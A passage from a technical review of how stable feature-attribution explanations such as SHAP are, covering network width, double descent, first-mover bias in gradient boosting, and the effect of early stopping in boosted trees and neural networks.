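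Agreement on the top five features was measured by Jaccard similarity, which is the number of features that two sets share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. Boosted trees scored 0.80 and the random forest 0.76, so two runs typically shared more than four of their top five features. The "baseline" network scored 0.38, or fewer than three shared features. On the full ranking, logistic regression had the highest average rank correlation, at 0.917. The tree ensembles scored only 0.76 to 0.79, because they gave many features almost no importance and the order of those features was largely noise.

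The baseline network seems to be the smallest of the three, since the paper's conclusions single out the small network's rankings as undependable. It had two hidden units and 99 parameters, and was trained on 4,771 shipments. The largest network had about 11,500 parameters. If excess parameters were the main cause of instability, the two-unit network should have been the most stable.

Inconsistent training may be a simpler cause of its poor result. The standard deviation of its test accuracy was 2.3 percentage points, compared with 0.9 for each of the larger networks, and Balfaqih and Arief think training sometimes ended in a poor solution. Some of the disagreement may therefore come from comparing good models with bad ones.

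Each seed also produced a new split into training and test data, so the training examples and the explained shipments changed along with the random choices in training. Logistic regression has a single best solution for any given training set, so its correlation must have fallen below 1 because of the changing data and shipments or the approximate version of SHAP.

Network size did affect which features the explanations emphasised. The two smaller networks and logistic regression relied heavily on the destination country, while the largest network and the tree ensembles relied more on quantity, price, weight and value. Enlarging a network may therefore change its explanations, whether or not it makes them more stable.

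Simple models can also be stable because they cannot express many relationships. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* gives the example of an outcome that depends on education multiplied by experience. Boosted trees can learn the product, but logistic regression has to approximate it with a sum, so their attributions differ. In 35.4% of the paper's comparisons between models that made the same predictions, the rank correlation between attributions was below 0.5. More data would not remove the gap between trees and linear models, because the linear model would still fit a sum, only with less variation.

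*SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management* (2025) used the same Taiwanese credit data as the Bank of England study. The researchers trained 100 boosted-tree models with different seeds and measured how closely their feature rankings agreed using Kendall's W, which is 1 when all rankings are identical. With 100 rankings, W almost equals the average rank correlation between pairs. W was 0.98 for all 79 features and 0.93 for the top five. The customer's credit limit ranked first in 96 models and second in the other four.

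Agreement was much lower for some features of middling importance. One indicator of repayment status took 25 different positions, from 15th to 61st. W was only 0.34 for the six features whose ranks varied most, but the researchers chose them for that reason, so the figure doesn't represent middling features in general.

These 100 trees probably had more adjustable numbers than any of the Bank of England's networks, yet the leading feature hardly changed. Each tree was up to five levels deep and so could have up to 32 outputs, which gives up to 3,200 output values in total, plus the thresholds at which the trees split the data. However, the two studies prepared the data differently. The tree study turned each repayment status into several yes-or-no features, which divided its importance among them and made it easier for the credit limit to come first.

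Together, these studies support the claim that networks tend to give less stable explanations than simpler models, and so do the impossibility paper's results on breast tumours. But the studies do not suggest that the number of parameters is the reason, since some of the least stable networks were tiny.

### The number of solutions and the distance between them

The view about parameters assumes that a larger choice of good solutions makes explanations less stable. Apicella and colleagues tested a version of this idea with about 8,000 networks. They used five data sets and four batch sizes (the number of examples in each training step), and trained four pools of 100 networks for each combination. Three pools each varied one source of randomness (the starting weights, the data order or the dropout), and the fourth varied all three together.

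They compared attributions from four methods, using the top 5%, 10%, 20% and 25% of features. Changing the starting weights generally caused the most disagreement on tabular data, even though it produced the fewest near-best models. Varying everything at once had much the same effect as varying the starting weights alone. On the image data, a looser tolerance admitted more models but hardly changed the agreement.

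This is evidence against explaining instability by the number of solutions alone. All the pools for one data set used the same architecture and training data, so they had the same full Rashomon set. That set therefore cannot explain why attributions agreed more in some pools than in others. The difference must lie in which solutions training reached and how far apart they were. A hundred near-copies of one network would count as a hundred solutions but give almost the same explanation.

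The researchers' own count is less informative, because it mostly reflects how much accuracy varied within a pool rather than how many different solutions exist. On a data set of spoken letters, for example, the standard deviation of accuracy was 1.6 percentage points when the starting weights varied and 0.9 points when the dropout varied. If accuracies follow a bell curve, the best of 100 models will be about 2.5 standard deviations above the average. About 27 models would then fall within 3 points of the best when the starting weights varied, and about 80 when the dropout varied.

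Apicella and colleagues used one network size for tabular data and another for images, so they could not test the effect of width. In a much wider network, good solutions might be further apart, or training might bring them closer together.

### Larger networks and unstable predictions

The strongest support for the view about parameters comes from research on predictions. *Empirical Evidence of the Hidden Costs of Overparameterization*, presented at NeurIPS in 2025, compares simpler models with models that have far more parameters than training examples. The overparameterised models could match or beat the simpler ones on average scores, but their predictions for individuals varied much more between training runs, even when the data stayed the same. With enough data, logistic regression became almost perfectly stable, but the overparameterised models' predictions could still vary.

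Miller and Blume (2026), in *Diagnostics for Individual-Level Prediction Instability in Machine Learning for Healthcare*, ran similar tests on simulated data and on records of heart-attack patients. They trained each model 100 times and recorded the range of the middle 95% of predictions for each person. They also calculated how often two versions of a model would lead to different decisions. For example, if 30 of the 100 versions recommend treatment for a patient and 70 do not, 42% of pairs disagree.

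The models fitted to the simulated data were logistic regression with 6 parameters, a network with 281 and another with 33,841. Their average scores were almost the same. With 5,000 training cases, every type of model was right 74.0% to 74.1% of the time. Yet the networks' predictions for individuals were substantially less stable than those of logistic regression, especially for people at intermediate risk. In overparameterised networks, changing only the random seed could move predictions about as much as replacing the entire training set.

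Unstable predictions imply unstable SHAP values, because the SHAP values for a prediction add up to the difference between that prediction and the model's average prediction. Suppose a network predicts a 20% risk for a patient, then 40% after retraining, and its average prediction over all patients is 30% both times. The patient's SHAP values add up to −10 percentage points before retraining and +10 after, so at least one value must have changed. The ranking of features by absolute SHAP value could stay the same if every value only changed sign.

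Neither study isolates the effect of size. Miller and Blume's larger network had two hidden layers of 180 units, while the smaller one had a single layer of 40, so they differed in depth as well as width. The simulated outcomes came from a logistic model with some added complications, which favours logistic regression. There is also some evidence against the finding that more data may not help, at least for explanations. Apicella and colleagues cite Poiret and colleagues (2023), who found that explanations tend to become more stable with more training data.

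### How growth can make a model more stable

Statisticians long expected a model's predictions to become more variable as the model grew, because a flexible model can follow the noise in its training data. This holds only up to a point. For a linear model with independent, normally distributed inputs, all with a variance of 1, and with noise of variance 1 in the target, there are exact formulas for how much the noise makes predictions vary. With n training examples and p weights, the variance is

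p / (n − p − 1) when p is less than n − 1

n / (p − n − 1) when p is more than n + 1

The second formula assumes that all weights start at zero, which leads to the minimum-norm solution. If the weights instead start at random values with variance 1/p, a common choice, the part of them that training leaves unchanged adds 1 − n/p to the variance. The table gives both parts of the variance for 100 training examples.

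| Weights | Variance from noise in the data | Variance from the random start |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.11 | 0 |
| 50 | 1.02 | 0 |
| 90 | 10.0 | 0 |
| 110 | 11.1 | 0.09 |
| 200 | 1.01 | 0.50 |
| 1,000 | 0.11 | 0.90 |

The effect of noise peaks where the number of weights is close to the number of examples. The model then has just enough freedom to fit every noisy target, but only with extreme weights. With many more weights, it can fit the same targets by changing each weight a little. Test error can therefore fall, rise to a peak and fall again as a model grows, a pattern called double descent. Because the inputs are independent, the variances of the individual SHAP values add up to the same totals, so explanations follow the same pattern.

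In this example, the model with 10 weights is the most stable, but the one with 1,000 is far more stable than the one with 110. In the same way, networks could be less stable than simple models and still become more stable as they grow. The effect of size also depends on what changes between training runs. Growing from 110 to 1,000 weights reduces the effect of new noise but increases the effect of a new seed.

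The largest model is stable partly because its minimum-norm solution, with ten times as many weights as examples, recovers on average only a tenth of each correct weight. The table also leaves out variation from new training inputs, which change the part of the correct weights that the model recovers. Real networks can do better than this model because they learn which combinations of the inputs are useful.

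Experiments on real networks have found a similar pattern. Watson and colleagues cite Neal and colleagues (2018), who found that the variance of a network's predictions can fall as the network gets wider, and Yang and colleagues (2020), who found that the variance first rises and then falls.

*Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales* (2023) provides stronger evidence that width can help. Early in training, wide networks of different widths made nearly the same predictions for individual test cases, and on a simple image task they continued to agree throughout training. The variance due to the starting weights fell in inverse proportion to width, so quadrupling the width would roughly halve the typical difference between seeds.

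This is the opposite of the last column of the table, where the effect of the starting weights grows with the model. The scale of those weights is a likely reason. In the linear example, the untrained model's predictions are equally large at every model size, while researchers who study feature-learning networks usually choose starting weights so that the untrained network's output shrinks as the network gets wider. The scale may also explain the contrast with the result of Melamed and colleagues, whose bound does not weaken as a network gets wider.

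The agreement between wide networks has limits. The networks trained on a stream of new examples, whereas most networks for tabular data train many times over the same small data set. On harder tasks, including language modelling and a large image collection, the differences between networks of different widths grew as training went on. Averaging several narrow networks removed the variance from their starting weights, but the average still performed worse than one wide network. Width therefore affects what a network learns as well as how much it varies with its starting weights.

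### From similar predictions to similar explanations

If wide networks make the same predictions, their explanations may also agree, but this depends on the explanation method and on which inputs the predictions agree on. A SHAP value is an average of differences between two expected outputs, one with the feature known and one without. If two networks' outputs differ by at most ε on every input that SHAP uses, each expected output differs by at most ε, so each SHAP value differs by at most 2ε. For example, if their risk predictions always agree to within one percentage point, their SHAP values agree to within two percentage points.

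However, marginal SHAP also uses artificial combinations of inputs, and models that agree on ordinary test cases may still disagree on these. Even where the bound holds, features with nearly equal scores can still swap ranks.

Gradient attributions have no such bound. Suppose one network outputs f(x) and another outputs

f(x) + 0.01 × sin(100x)

Two models whose predictions never differ by more than 0.01 can still have gradients that differ by 1. Evidence that wide networks make similar predictions is therefore more reassuring for SHAP than for gradient methods.

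### Language models

Language models are the largest networks in common use, but some studies of their explanations vary something other than model size. Apicella and colleagues cite Bogaert and colleagues (2024), who found that language models with similar performance but different training settings could give quite different explanations for the same inputs. This finding extends the problem of unstable explanations to language models, but it doesn't show whether the problem is worse in larger ones.

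Paulo and Belrose found less overlap between larger sparse autoencoders, but this does not answer the question either. They changed the size of the autoencoder used to explain the language model, so the result does not show the effect of making the language model itself larger.

### Testing width alone

A direct test would train one architecture at many widths while keeping the data, explanation method and accuracy the same. The breast-tumour data would be a practical choice. With 30 inputs, one hidden layer and about 455 training cases, the number of parameters passes the number of cases at around 14 hidden units. Researchers could train perhaps 50 networks at each width, doubling the width from 4 to 4,096 to cover networks well below and well above that point.

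Accuracy is the hardest thing to keep the same, because wider networks often predict better. The researchers could set one narrow range of test accuracy for all widths and compare explanations only between networks within it. They would also need a rule for choosing the learning rate, since the best rate can change with width. They could run the experiment once with a fixed rate and once with a rate tuned for each width to see whether the choice matters.

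The researchers should first vary the starting weights with the data fixed, then vary the training data with the starting weights fixed, because the two effects can move in opposite directions. They should explain the same tumours with the same SHAP settings throughout. Measuring SHAP's own noise separately at each width would show whether it increases as networks grow.

If spare parameters are the main cause of instability, agreement between seeds should keep falling as the networks widen. If networks behave like the linear example, agreement between models trained on different data should be lowest at the width where the network can only just fit its training cases, then recover at greater widths. If correlated inputs are the main cause, width should make little difference, and mostly the same pairs of inputs should change places at every width.

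## How early stopping limits boosted trees, and what it does for their explanations

Changing only a model's size is easier with boosted trees than with neural networks, because each boosting round adds one tree. Early stopping sets the number of rounds automatically. If larger models give less stable explanations, early stopping should make boosted trees' explanations more stable.

### A single tree, a random forest and a boosted model

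A single decision tree divides the training cases into ever smaller groups and predicts one value for each final group, or leaf. Without a limit on its growth, it can give almost every training case its own leaf and memorise the noise. A single tree has no boosting rounds, so stopping it early means limiting its depth or requiring a minimum number of cases in each leaf. Günther and colleagues proved that a known depth limit also makes SHAP values more informative. But a depth limit does not determine which of two nearly identical features the tree splits on first.

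A random forest averages the predictions of independently trained trees. If each tree's prediction has variance v, and the predictions of any two trees have correlation c, the variance of the average over T trees is

v × (c + (1 − c) / T)

With v = 1 and c = 0.3, the variance is 1 for one tree, 0.37 for ten and 0.307 for a hundred. Adding trees takes computing time but does not make the forest overfit, so there is little reason to stop early. It also evens out the explanations. If 300 trees each picked one of five interchangeable features at random, each feature would be picked about 60 times, give or take 7. With 30,000 trees, each would be picked about 6,000 times, give or take 69, so the typical deviation falls from 12% to 1%.

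In gradient boosting, more rounds let the model fit finer detail, and eventually noise, so developers have to limit the number of trees.

### Boosting with a held-out check

For a model that predicts a number and measures its error by squared differences, boosting with early stopping works as follows:

1. Start with the same prediction for every case, F₀, which is the average target in the training data.
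2. For each training case, calculate the residual, which is the target minus the current prediction.
3. Fit a small tree, h, to the residuals.
4. Add a fraction η of the tree's output to the model, so that Fₜ(x) = Fₜ₋₁(x) + η × hₜ(x). The fraction η is the learning rate, often 0.1.
5. Calculate the new model's error on the held-out data. If it is the lowest so far, record the round.
6. Go back to step 2, unless a set number of rounds, called the patience, has passed without a new lowest error. In that case, keep the trees up to the recorded round and discard the rest.

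For yes-or-no outcomes, the residual is usually the outcome (1 or 0) minus the predicted probability.

Suppose the held-out error after each of the first eight rounds is 0.50, 0.41, 0.36, 0.37, 0.35, 0.36, 0.36 and 0.37. With a patience of one round, training stops after round 4 and keeps three trees. With a patience of three rounds, training stops after round 8 and keeps five trees. *ScoreStop* (2026) compares patience settings from 1 to 100 rounds and describes keeping the model with the lowest held-out error as standard practice.

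Early stopping suits boosting partly because training starts from a constant. Before the first round, every SHAP value is zero, and there are no random starting weights to affect the finished model. Each round moves the model a little further from the constant. Suppose a training case has a target of 12, the average target is 6, and every tree puts this case in a leaf of its own. At a learning rate of 0.1, the residual falls from 6 to 5.4 after one round, 2.1 after ten and 0.03 after fifty.

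The number of rounds therefore directly measures how closely the model can follow individual cases, as long as the learning rate and tree size stay the same. At a learning rate of 0.01, the same progress would take about ten times as many rounds.

The first trees in a boosted model are also a usable model on their own. Later rounds never change earlier trees, so the first 50 trees of a 500-tree model are exactly what training would have produced if it had stopped after round 50. The boosting library XGBoost can cut a trained model down to its earlier trees, and uses this to save the model from the best round. With the same background data, a model's SHAP values are the sum of the contributions from its trees, so a developer can train the model once and follow how an explanation changes from round to round.

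The theory of early stopping is mostly about prediction. *Reliable and scalable variable importance estimation via warm-start and early stopping* (2024) credits Zhang and Yu (2005) with the first proof that early stopping is optimal for one form of boosting, and Raskutti and colleagues with extending the result to many others. But low prediction error does not determine how a model divides importance between correlated features.

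### First-mover bias

In *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) propose a reason extra rounds might make explanations less stable. They also wrote *The Attribution Impossibility*.

Suppose features A and B are nearly interchangeable, and a tiny difference in the data leads the first tree to split on A. The tree removes part of the signal that A and B share, so both become less useful to later trees. But Caraker and colleagues argue that A keeps a slight advantage in the residuals, so later trees choose it more often. Over thousands of rounds, importance would concentrate on A. With another seed, the first tree might split on B, and importance would concentrate on B instead.

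They tested this on artificial data with 50 features in ten groups of five, where features in the same group were correlated and contributed equally to the target. For one group with a correlation of 0.9, they measured the share of the group's importance that went to its leading feature, which would be 20% if the model treated all five equally. In a single boosted model, this share rose steadily with the number of trees. It stayed flat when they averaged the explanations of separately trained models with the same total number of trees, although each of those models had a shorter sequence.

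Caraker and colleagues also compared a single model of about 15,000 trees with the best of 30 tuned models. They trained each kind of model 50 times, on new data each time, and measured stability as the average rank correlation between the resulting explanations. At a correlation of 0.9 within groups, the large model had a stability of 0.938 and the tuned model 0.958. They concluded that enlarging a single model makes its explanations less reproducible.

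### Whether the number of trees explains the difference

The large model was also less stable when the features were not correlated.

| Correlation within groups | Stability, tuned model | Stability, large model | Gap | Prediction error, tuned model | Prediction error, large model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.972 | 0.955 | 0.017 | 0.611 | 0.772 |
| 0.5 | 0.974 | 0.967 | 0.007 | 0.620 | 0.768 |
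| 0.7 | 0.967 | 0.958 | 0.009 | 0.619 | 0.758 |
| 0.9 | 0.958 | 0.938 | 0.020 | 0.613 | 0.733 |
| 0.95 | 0.952 | 0.927 | 0.025 | 0.610 | 0.728 |

The gap was 0.017 at zero correlation, almost as large as at a correlation of 0.9. First-mover bias cannot have caused the gap at zero, because uncorrelated features cannot stand in for one another. The large model's stability was also higher at 0.5 than at zero, although Caraker and colleagues write that it falls steadily as correlation rises. But the gap widens from 0.5 upwards, so correlation probably plays some part.

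Overfitting is a likely reason for the rest. The noise in the target had a standard deviation of 0.5, so even a perfect model would have had a mean squared error of about 0.25. At a correlation of 0.9, the large model exceeded this minimum by 0.287 and the tuned model by 0.126. Every repetition used new data, and a model that fits noise will give different explanations when the noise changes.

The stability score is also a poor measure of how models treat correlated features. Features in the same group are interchangeable by design, so with new data each time their order within the group is random under any method. If the ten groups themselves always stayed in the right order, the expected sum of squared rank differences would be 20 per group, or 200 in total, and

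ρ = 1 − 6 × 200 / (50 × (50² − 1)) ≈ 0.990

Any further loss of stability must come from features in different groups swapping ranks. Concentration can cause this by raising one feature of a weaker group above the features of a stronger group, but other variation in the scores can also cause it.

Caraker and colleagues also measured how unequally each model treated the features within a group, by dividing the standard deviation of their importance by the mean. The results are better evidence for their view. With no correlation, the tuned and large models had similar ratios, 0.163 and 0.170, but at a correlation of 0.9 the ratios were 0.232 and 0.258. However, this inequality does not fully determine stability, because tuning the large model's depth and learning rate raised its stability from 0.938 to 0.948 even though its ratio also rose, to 0.271.

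Other comparisons also suggest that the number of trees matters less than the headline result implies. A single model with 2,000 trees had a stability of 0.956, almost the same as the tuned model. When the target depended nonlinearly on the features, the tuned version of the large model was more stable than the best of 30 at correlations of 0.7 and 0.9, but not at 0.95.

Random forests provide a further check because their trees do not depend on one another. At a correlation of 0.9, a forest had a stability of 0.978, higher than either boosted model. But its top five features overlapped less between repetitions (0.375) than those of the large model (0.433) or the tuned one (0.546). First-mover bias cannot explain this variation. The forest also predicted poorly, with an error of 0.957, which may be part of the reason.

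The best support for the claim about large models comes from real data on 21,263 superconducting materials. Every run used the same data split, so changes in the data could not have caused the variation. The large model's stability was 0.721, compared with 0.840 for the tuned model, although its prediction error was only 1.5% higher. However, the large model also limited each tree to a small random selection of the features, which adds variation of its own, so the number of trees may not account for the whole difference in stability.

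### Boosting with straight lines

A simple calculation shows whether fitting one feature first gives it an advantage. Two features, A and B, each have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is 0.9. The target is A + B. Each round fits a straight line, instead of a tree, to the residuals, using whichever feature has the higher covariance with them, and adds 0.1 times that line to the model.

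At the start, both features have a covariance of 1.9 with the target. Suppose the tie goes to A. The fitted line has a slope of 1.9, so A gets a weight of 0.19 and the residual becomes 0.81A + B. The covariances with the residual are now

A: 0.81 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.71

B: 0.9 × 0.81 + 1 = 1.729

The second round therefore uses B. Fitting A first has put A at a disadvantage.

| Round | Feature fitted | Weight of A | Weight of B | Larger feature's share |
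|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 0.190 | 0 | 100% |
| 2 | B | 0.190 | 0.173 | 52% |
| 3 | B | 0.190 | 0.329 | 63% |
| 4 | A | 0.331 | 0.329 | 50% |
| 5 | B | 0.331 | 0.456 | 58% |
| 6 | A | 0.447 | 0.456 | 50% |

The correct weights are (1, 1), and each round updates the feature whose weight is further from its correct value. The difference between the two covariances is always 0.1 times the difference between the amounts by which the two weights still fall short. Any lead one feature gains is therefore temporary, and importance becomes more equal as rounds are added.

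Caraker and colleagues give a different example in an appendix, where the target is A plus noise and B has no effect of its own. After one round on A, the possible reduction in squared error is 1.23 times as large for A as for B, and they present this as the start of first-mover bias. But the ratio was already 1.23 before the first round, because only A affects the target, and boosting would find A whichever feature it used first. If the first round had used B, the covariances with the residual would have been 0.919 for A and 0.81 for B, so the second round would still have chosen A.

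The appendix acknowledges that linear boosting produces no lasting concentration when both features matter. It attributes the concentration in real models to three things that trees add: splits at a threshold, several levels of splits, and the random selection of features for each tree.

Threshold splits do not seem to be enough on their own. Suppose A and B are normally distributed, data are unlimited, and each tree makes one split. The first tree splits A at its mean and predicts 1.52 above the split and −1.52 below it. After the model adds a tenth of this prediction, the average residual is 1.36 above A's mean and 1.41 above B's, so splitting on B gives the second tree a better fit. Choosing a different threshold for A narrows the gap but does not close it.

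Deeper trees use correlated features unequally, but often for reasons that have little to do with correlation. *The Attribution Impossibility* reports that trees ten levels deep used a group's dominant feature 2.2 times as often as the others at a correlation of only 0.3, and 2.5 times as often at 0.9. For trees with one split, the ratio rose from 1.3 to 2.0 between the same two correlations. Random feature selection can lead the model to use one feature in several early rounds while the others are unavailable, but in the linear calculation the others would then catch up. It is still unclear how these effects combine in a real model.

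Stopping sooner can also make explanations less stable. Suppose chance differences in a small training set give A an initial covariance of 1.92 with the target and B one of 1.88. The first three rounds all go to A, so A would get all the credit if training stopped there. With enough rounds, the weights approach (1.2, 0.8) and A's share falls to 60%. If a new training set reversed the two covariances, A's share would drop from 100% to 0% in the model stopped after three rounds, but only from 60% to 40% in the fully trained one. With a held-out check, training would normally run for more than three rounds here.

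### The freight study

Boosted trees gave the most stable leading features in Balfaqih and Arief's freight study. Their model probably did not use early stopping, so early stopping is unlikely to explain the stability. Balfaqih and Arief built the model with scikit-learn and do not state the number of rounds or whether they turned early stopping on. According to the documentation for *HistGradientBoostingClassifier*, early stopping is on by default only with more than 10,000 training cases or when the user supplies separate held-out data. The study had about 4,771 training cases, so with the default settings the model would have run for a fixed 100 rounds.

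The seed also has little effect under the default settings. In scikit-learn's version of boosting, it controls only the sampling used to group feature values into bins and, if early stopping is on, the choice of held-out cases. The variation between runs therefore came mostly from the new split into training and test data, and perhaps from the approximate version of SHAP. Early stopping would have added variation, because each run would have held out different cases and training might have stopped at a different round.

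A fixed limit of 100 rounds with at most 31 leaves per tree still restricts the boosted model, and this may have helped keep its leading features stable. But the random forest in the same study had 300 trees and no early stopping, and its leading features were almost as stable.

### How much stopping steadies explanations

None of these experiments compares the same boosted models with and without early stopping. *The Attribution Impossibility* comes closest, testing 27 combinations of learning rate, tree depth and number of rounds on artificial data with interchangeable features. Changing the number of rounds between 50, 100 and 500 changed the flip rate by only about 2 percentage points. The lowest flip rate, 38.7%, came from a model with 500 rounds. At a correlation of 0.9, no combination brought the flip rate below 47.2%.

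The flip rate measures how often two features swap places, not how unequally a model uses them, so extra rounds could still have increased the concentration. But the theory in *The Attribution Impossibility* gives no reason to expect an increase. For two features with a correlation of 0.9, it assumes that 100 trees split 84 times on the first feature chosen and 16 times on the other, and that 1,000 trees split 840 and 160 times, so the shares stay the same. The rise in concentration that Caraker and colleagues measured therefore conflicts with their formula.

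Researchers could test this directly with little extra training. They could train 50 models for 2,000 rounds on the same data, with different seeds, and calculate each model's explanations every 50 rounds. If early stopping makes explanations more stable, the models' explanations should agree more at the round with the lowest held-out error than at round 2,000. To test for first-mover bias, researchers could force the first few trees to use feature A in half of the models and feature B in the other half. If the first feature has a lasting advantage, the two halves should still favour different features hundreds of rounds later.

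Until someone runs such a test, the best-supported benefit of early stopping is that it limits overfitting, which probably makes explanations vary less when the training data change. Early stopping cannot give interchangeable features a stable order of importance. There is some evidence that very long training concentrates importance on fewer of the correlated features, but the cause is uncertain.

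## Why early stopping is harder to use in neural networks

Developers of neural networks also stop training early. *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares* (Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani, 2018) traces the practice back to at least 1989. Developers keep the weights from the epoch (one pass through the training data) with the lowest held-out error, which often improves predictions. But a network starts from random weights, whereas a boosted model starts from a constant, so stopping early keeps more of the random starting weights' influence in the finished network.

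### What stopping achieves in a linear model

In linear regression trained by gradient descent, an exact formula gives the effect of stopping early. For example, if two inputs each have a standard deviation of 1 and their correlation is 0.98, the data have a variance of 1.98 in the direction where both inputs rise together and 0.02 in the direction where one rises as the other falls. Gradient descent learns the sum of the two weights from the first direction and, independently, the difference between them from the second.

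Let w be the current sum or difference, w* the value that fits the training data best, and s the variance in the matching direction. A step of size η on half the mean squared error gives

new w = w − ηs(w − w*)

so each step multiplies the remaining distance to w* by (1 − ηs). If both weights start at zero, then after t steps

w = [1 − (1 − ηs)^t] × w*

The factor in square brackets is the share of the best fit that training has reached in that direction. Ridge regression, which is linear regression with weight decay, instead multiplies w* by s / (s + λ), where λ is the strength of the penalty. Ali and colleagues match the two methods by setting λ to 1/(ηt). The table uses this match with a step size of 0.1.

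| Steps | Sum, early stopping | Sum, ridge | Difference, early stopping | Difference, ridge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 98.8% | 79.8% | 3.9% | 3.8% |
| 200 | 100% | 97.5% | 33% | 29% |
| 2,000 | 100% | 99.7% | 98% | 80% |

Early stopping and ridge both shrink the difference much more than the sum. Ali and colleagues proved that when training starts from zero and takes very small steps, the expected squared error of the stopped weights is at most 1.69 times that of the matching ridge weights. *High-dimensional dynamics of generalization error in neural networks* (Advani and Saxe, 2017) works out an example in which the best stopping time gives a prediction error within 3% of that from the best ridge penalty.

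Advani and Saxe also explain why stopping early helps. Training overfits most in the directions where the data vary least, and it reaches those directions last. Suppose the example has 100 training cases and the noise in the target has a standard deviation of 1. The difference between a fully trained model's two weights would then have a standard deviation of 1 across training sets. After 20 steps, that standard deviation is only 0.04. Early stopping can therefore make explanations much more stable when the training data change, provided the weights start at zero.

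### What stopping leaves of a random start

If w starts at a random value w₀, the formula gains a second term:

w = [1 − (1 − ηs)^t] × w* + (1 − ηs)^t × w₀

The fraction of the random initial weights that remains equals the fraction of the fit not yet learned, so stopping earlier keeps more of the seed's influence. In directions where the data do not vary, s is zero and the initial weights never decay. Advani and Saxe call these directions the frozen subspace.

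The earlier model with two weights and one training case has one frozen direction, the difference between the weights. Suppose training stops when their sum has risen from 0.2 to 1.1, which is halfway to its final value of 2.

| Starting weights | Weights when the sum is 1.1 | Weights at the end of training |
|---|---|---|
| (0.6, −0.4) | (1.05, 0.05) | (1.5, 0.5) |
| (−0.4, 0.6) | (0.05, 1.05) | (0.5, 1.5) |

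In the first row, the difference stays at 1.0 throughout. The first input gets 21 times as much credit as the second at the halfway point, but only 3 times as much at the end. In the second row, the ratios are the same but the second input gets more credit. Weight decay has the opposite effect, since it removes more of the seed's influence the longer training lasts. Early stopping resembles ridge regression only when the weights start at zero. When they start at random values, early stopping keeps them near those values, while weight decay pulls them towards zero.

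When inputs are near-copies of each other, the best stopping point depends on what changes between training runs. In the earlier example, the inputs have a correlation of 0.98. If the random start gives the difference between their weights a standard deviation of 1 across seeds, then after 20 steps the seed contributes a standard deviation of 0.96 and noise in the data contributes 0.04. After 2,000 steps, the seed contributes 0.02 and the noise 0.98. If both the seed and the data change, explanations are most stable after about 350 steps, when each contributes 0.5. If only the seed changes, longer training always makes explanations more stable.

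Small starting weights reduce the problem, and Advani and Saxe conclude that early stopping protects against overfitting only when combined with them. *Minnorm training* (2018) describes an algorithm that removes the leftover part directly by shrinking the weights in the frozen directions. In linear networks with several layers, this algorithm reached the same test error whatever the scale of the starting weights, unlike plain gradient descent.

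### From linear models to real networks

Part of this analysis carries over to deeper networks. Advani and Saxe studied networks with many layers, a single output and small starting weights, but no nonlinear functions. These networks still learn the directions with the most variance first, and the frozen directions stay frozen. For nonlinear networks, Advani and Saxe relied on simulations, which supported the same general pattern.

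Very wide networks behave almost as linear functions of their weights, so a version of the formula applies to them. *Reliable and scalable variable importance estimation via warm-start and early stopping* derives the same factor for these networks, using patterns in the network's predictions for the training cases instead of directions in the inputs. The network fits some of these patterns much faster than others. In an ordinary network, the hidden units change during training, which also changes the patterns and how fast the network fits them, so the formula is only a rough guide.

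None of these studies compared attributions from different seeds at different stopping times, so for nonlinear networks the claim that early stopping preserves the seed's influence is based on theory. This effect also matters less for networks that start from shared pretrained weights, because stopping early keeps every run close to the same starting point.

### Every weight is present from the first step

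Stopping a boosted model early limits its size, but a neural network has all its weights before training starts. Even untrained, it computes an arbitrary function of its inputs, and SHAP would assign those inputs scores. Early stopping limits only how far the weights move from their initial values.

The number of epochs is also a poor measure of how much a network has learned. A higher learning rate makes each step larger, and a smaller batch size puts more steps into each epoch. Deep networks that start with very small weights learn slowly at first and then quickly, as Advani and Saxe show. So after ten epochs, one network may have learned almost nothing while another has nearly finished learning.

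When a large network is trained for a long time, its held-out error may hardly rise, which leaves no clear point at which to stop. The network's explanations may still be changing during this time. Advani and Saxe found in simulations that long training did less damage to very large networks than to medium-sized ones, which is consistent with the double descent described earlier.

### Held-out error can fall twice

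A network's held-out error sometimes falls, rises and then falls again as training continues. Researchers call this epoch-wise double descent, by analogy with the double descent that occurs as model size increases. The survey *Regularisation in neural networks* (2026) describes it as a way that training for long enough can correct overfitting in sufficiently large networks. A standard stopping rule could end training before the error falls again.

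The same pattern can occur in a linear model that learns from two independent inputs at very different speeds. Suppose input A has a variance of 1 and input B a variance of 0.001, and the step size is 0.1. A accounts for 1 unit of variance in the target and B for 4. Fitting either input completely also adds 1 unit of error from noise in the training data. If f is the share of an input's effect that the model has fitted, that input contributes an error of

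signal × (1 − f)² + 1 × f²

where the signal is 1 for A and 4 for B. The total starts at 5 and falls to 4.5 after 7 steps, when the model has fitted about half of A's effect. It climbs back to 4.95 by step 50 as the model fits the noise along with A. Only then does B begin to matter, and the error falls to 1.8 after about 16,000 steps before settling at 2. A rule with a patience of 500 steps would keep the model from step 7.

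The two low points also have different explanations. At step 7 nearly all the credit goes to A, while at step 16,000 B gets more credit than A. Putting both inputs on the same scale would solve the problem here, but this is harder to do for the features that a network's hidden layers compute.

Stopping at the first low point is sometimes the better choice. *A Data-dependent Early Stopping Rule using Rademacher Complexity with L1-norm* (2026) calls early stopping "beneficial" if the error at that point is lower than the error after unlimited training. According to the paper, epoch-wise double descent typically happens when a model has many more parameters than training examples. Developers are also most likely to worry about unstable explanations in this situation.

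Developers can avoid stopping too early by training for a long time, saving the weights at every epoch and choosing the best set afterwards. *Double Descent and Overparameterization in Particle Physics Data* (2025) tested this on networks that classify particle collisions. With 3,000 training events, choosing the best epoch removed the peak in error that otherwise appeared at intermediate network sizes. With 150,000 events and a deeper network, a peak remained. The researchers chose the best epoch using the test data, so the results look somewhat better than developers could expect in practice.

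### Stopping before the exceptions count

Held-out data usually contain the same shortcuts as the training data. A network that detected only the background would correctly classify about 95% of held-out photographs like those in the Waterbirds training set, so a stopping rule based on average error would not reveal the network's reliance on the background.

Networks also tend to learn simple features first, so stopping early can leave a network that has learned little besides the shortcut. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) compared short and long training on three data sets, measuring average accuracy and accuracy in the worst group, such as waterbirds on land. The third data set, MultiNLI, consists of sentence pairs in which words like "never" are a misleading clue that the sentences contradict each other.

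| Data set | Length of training | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
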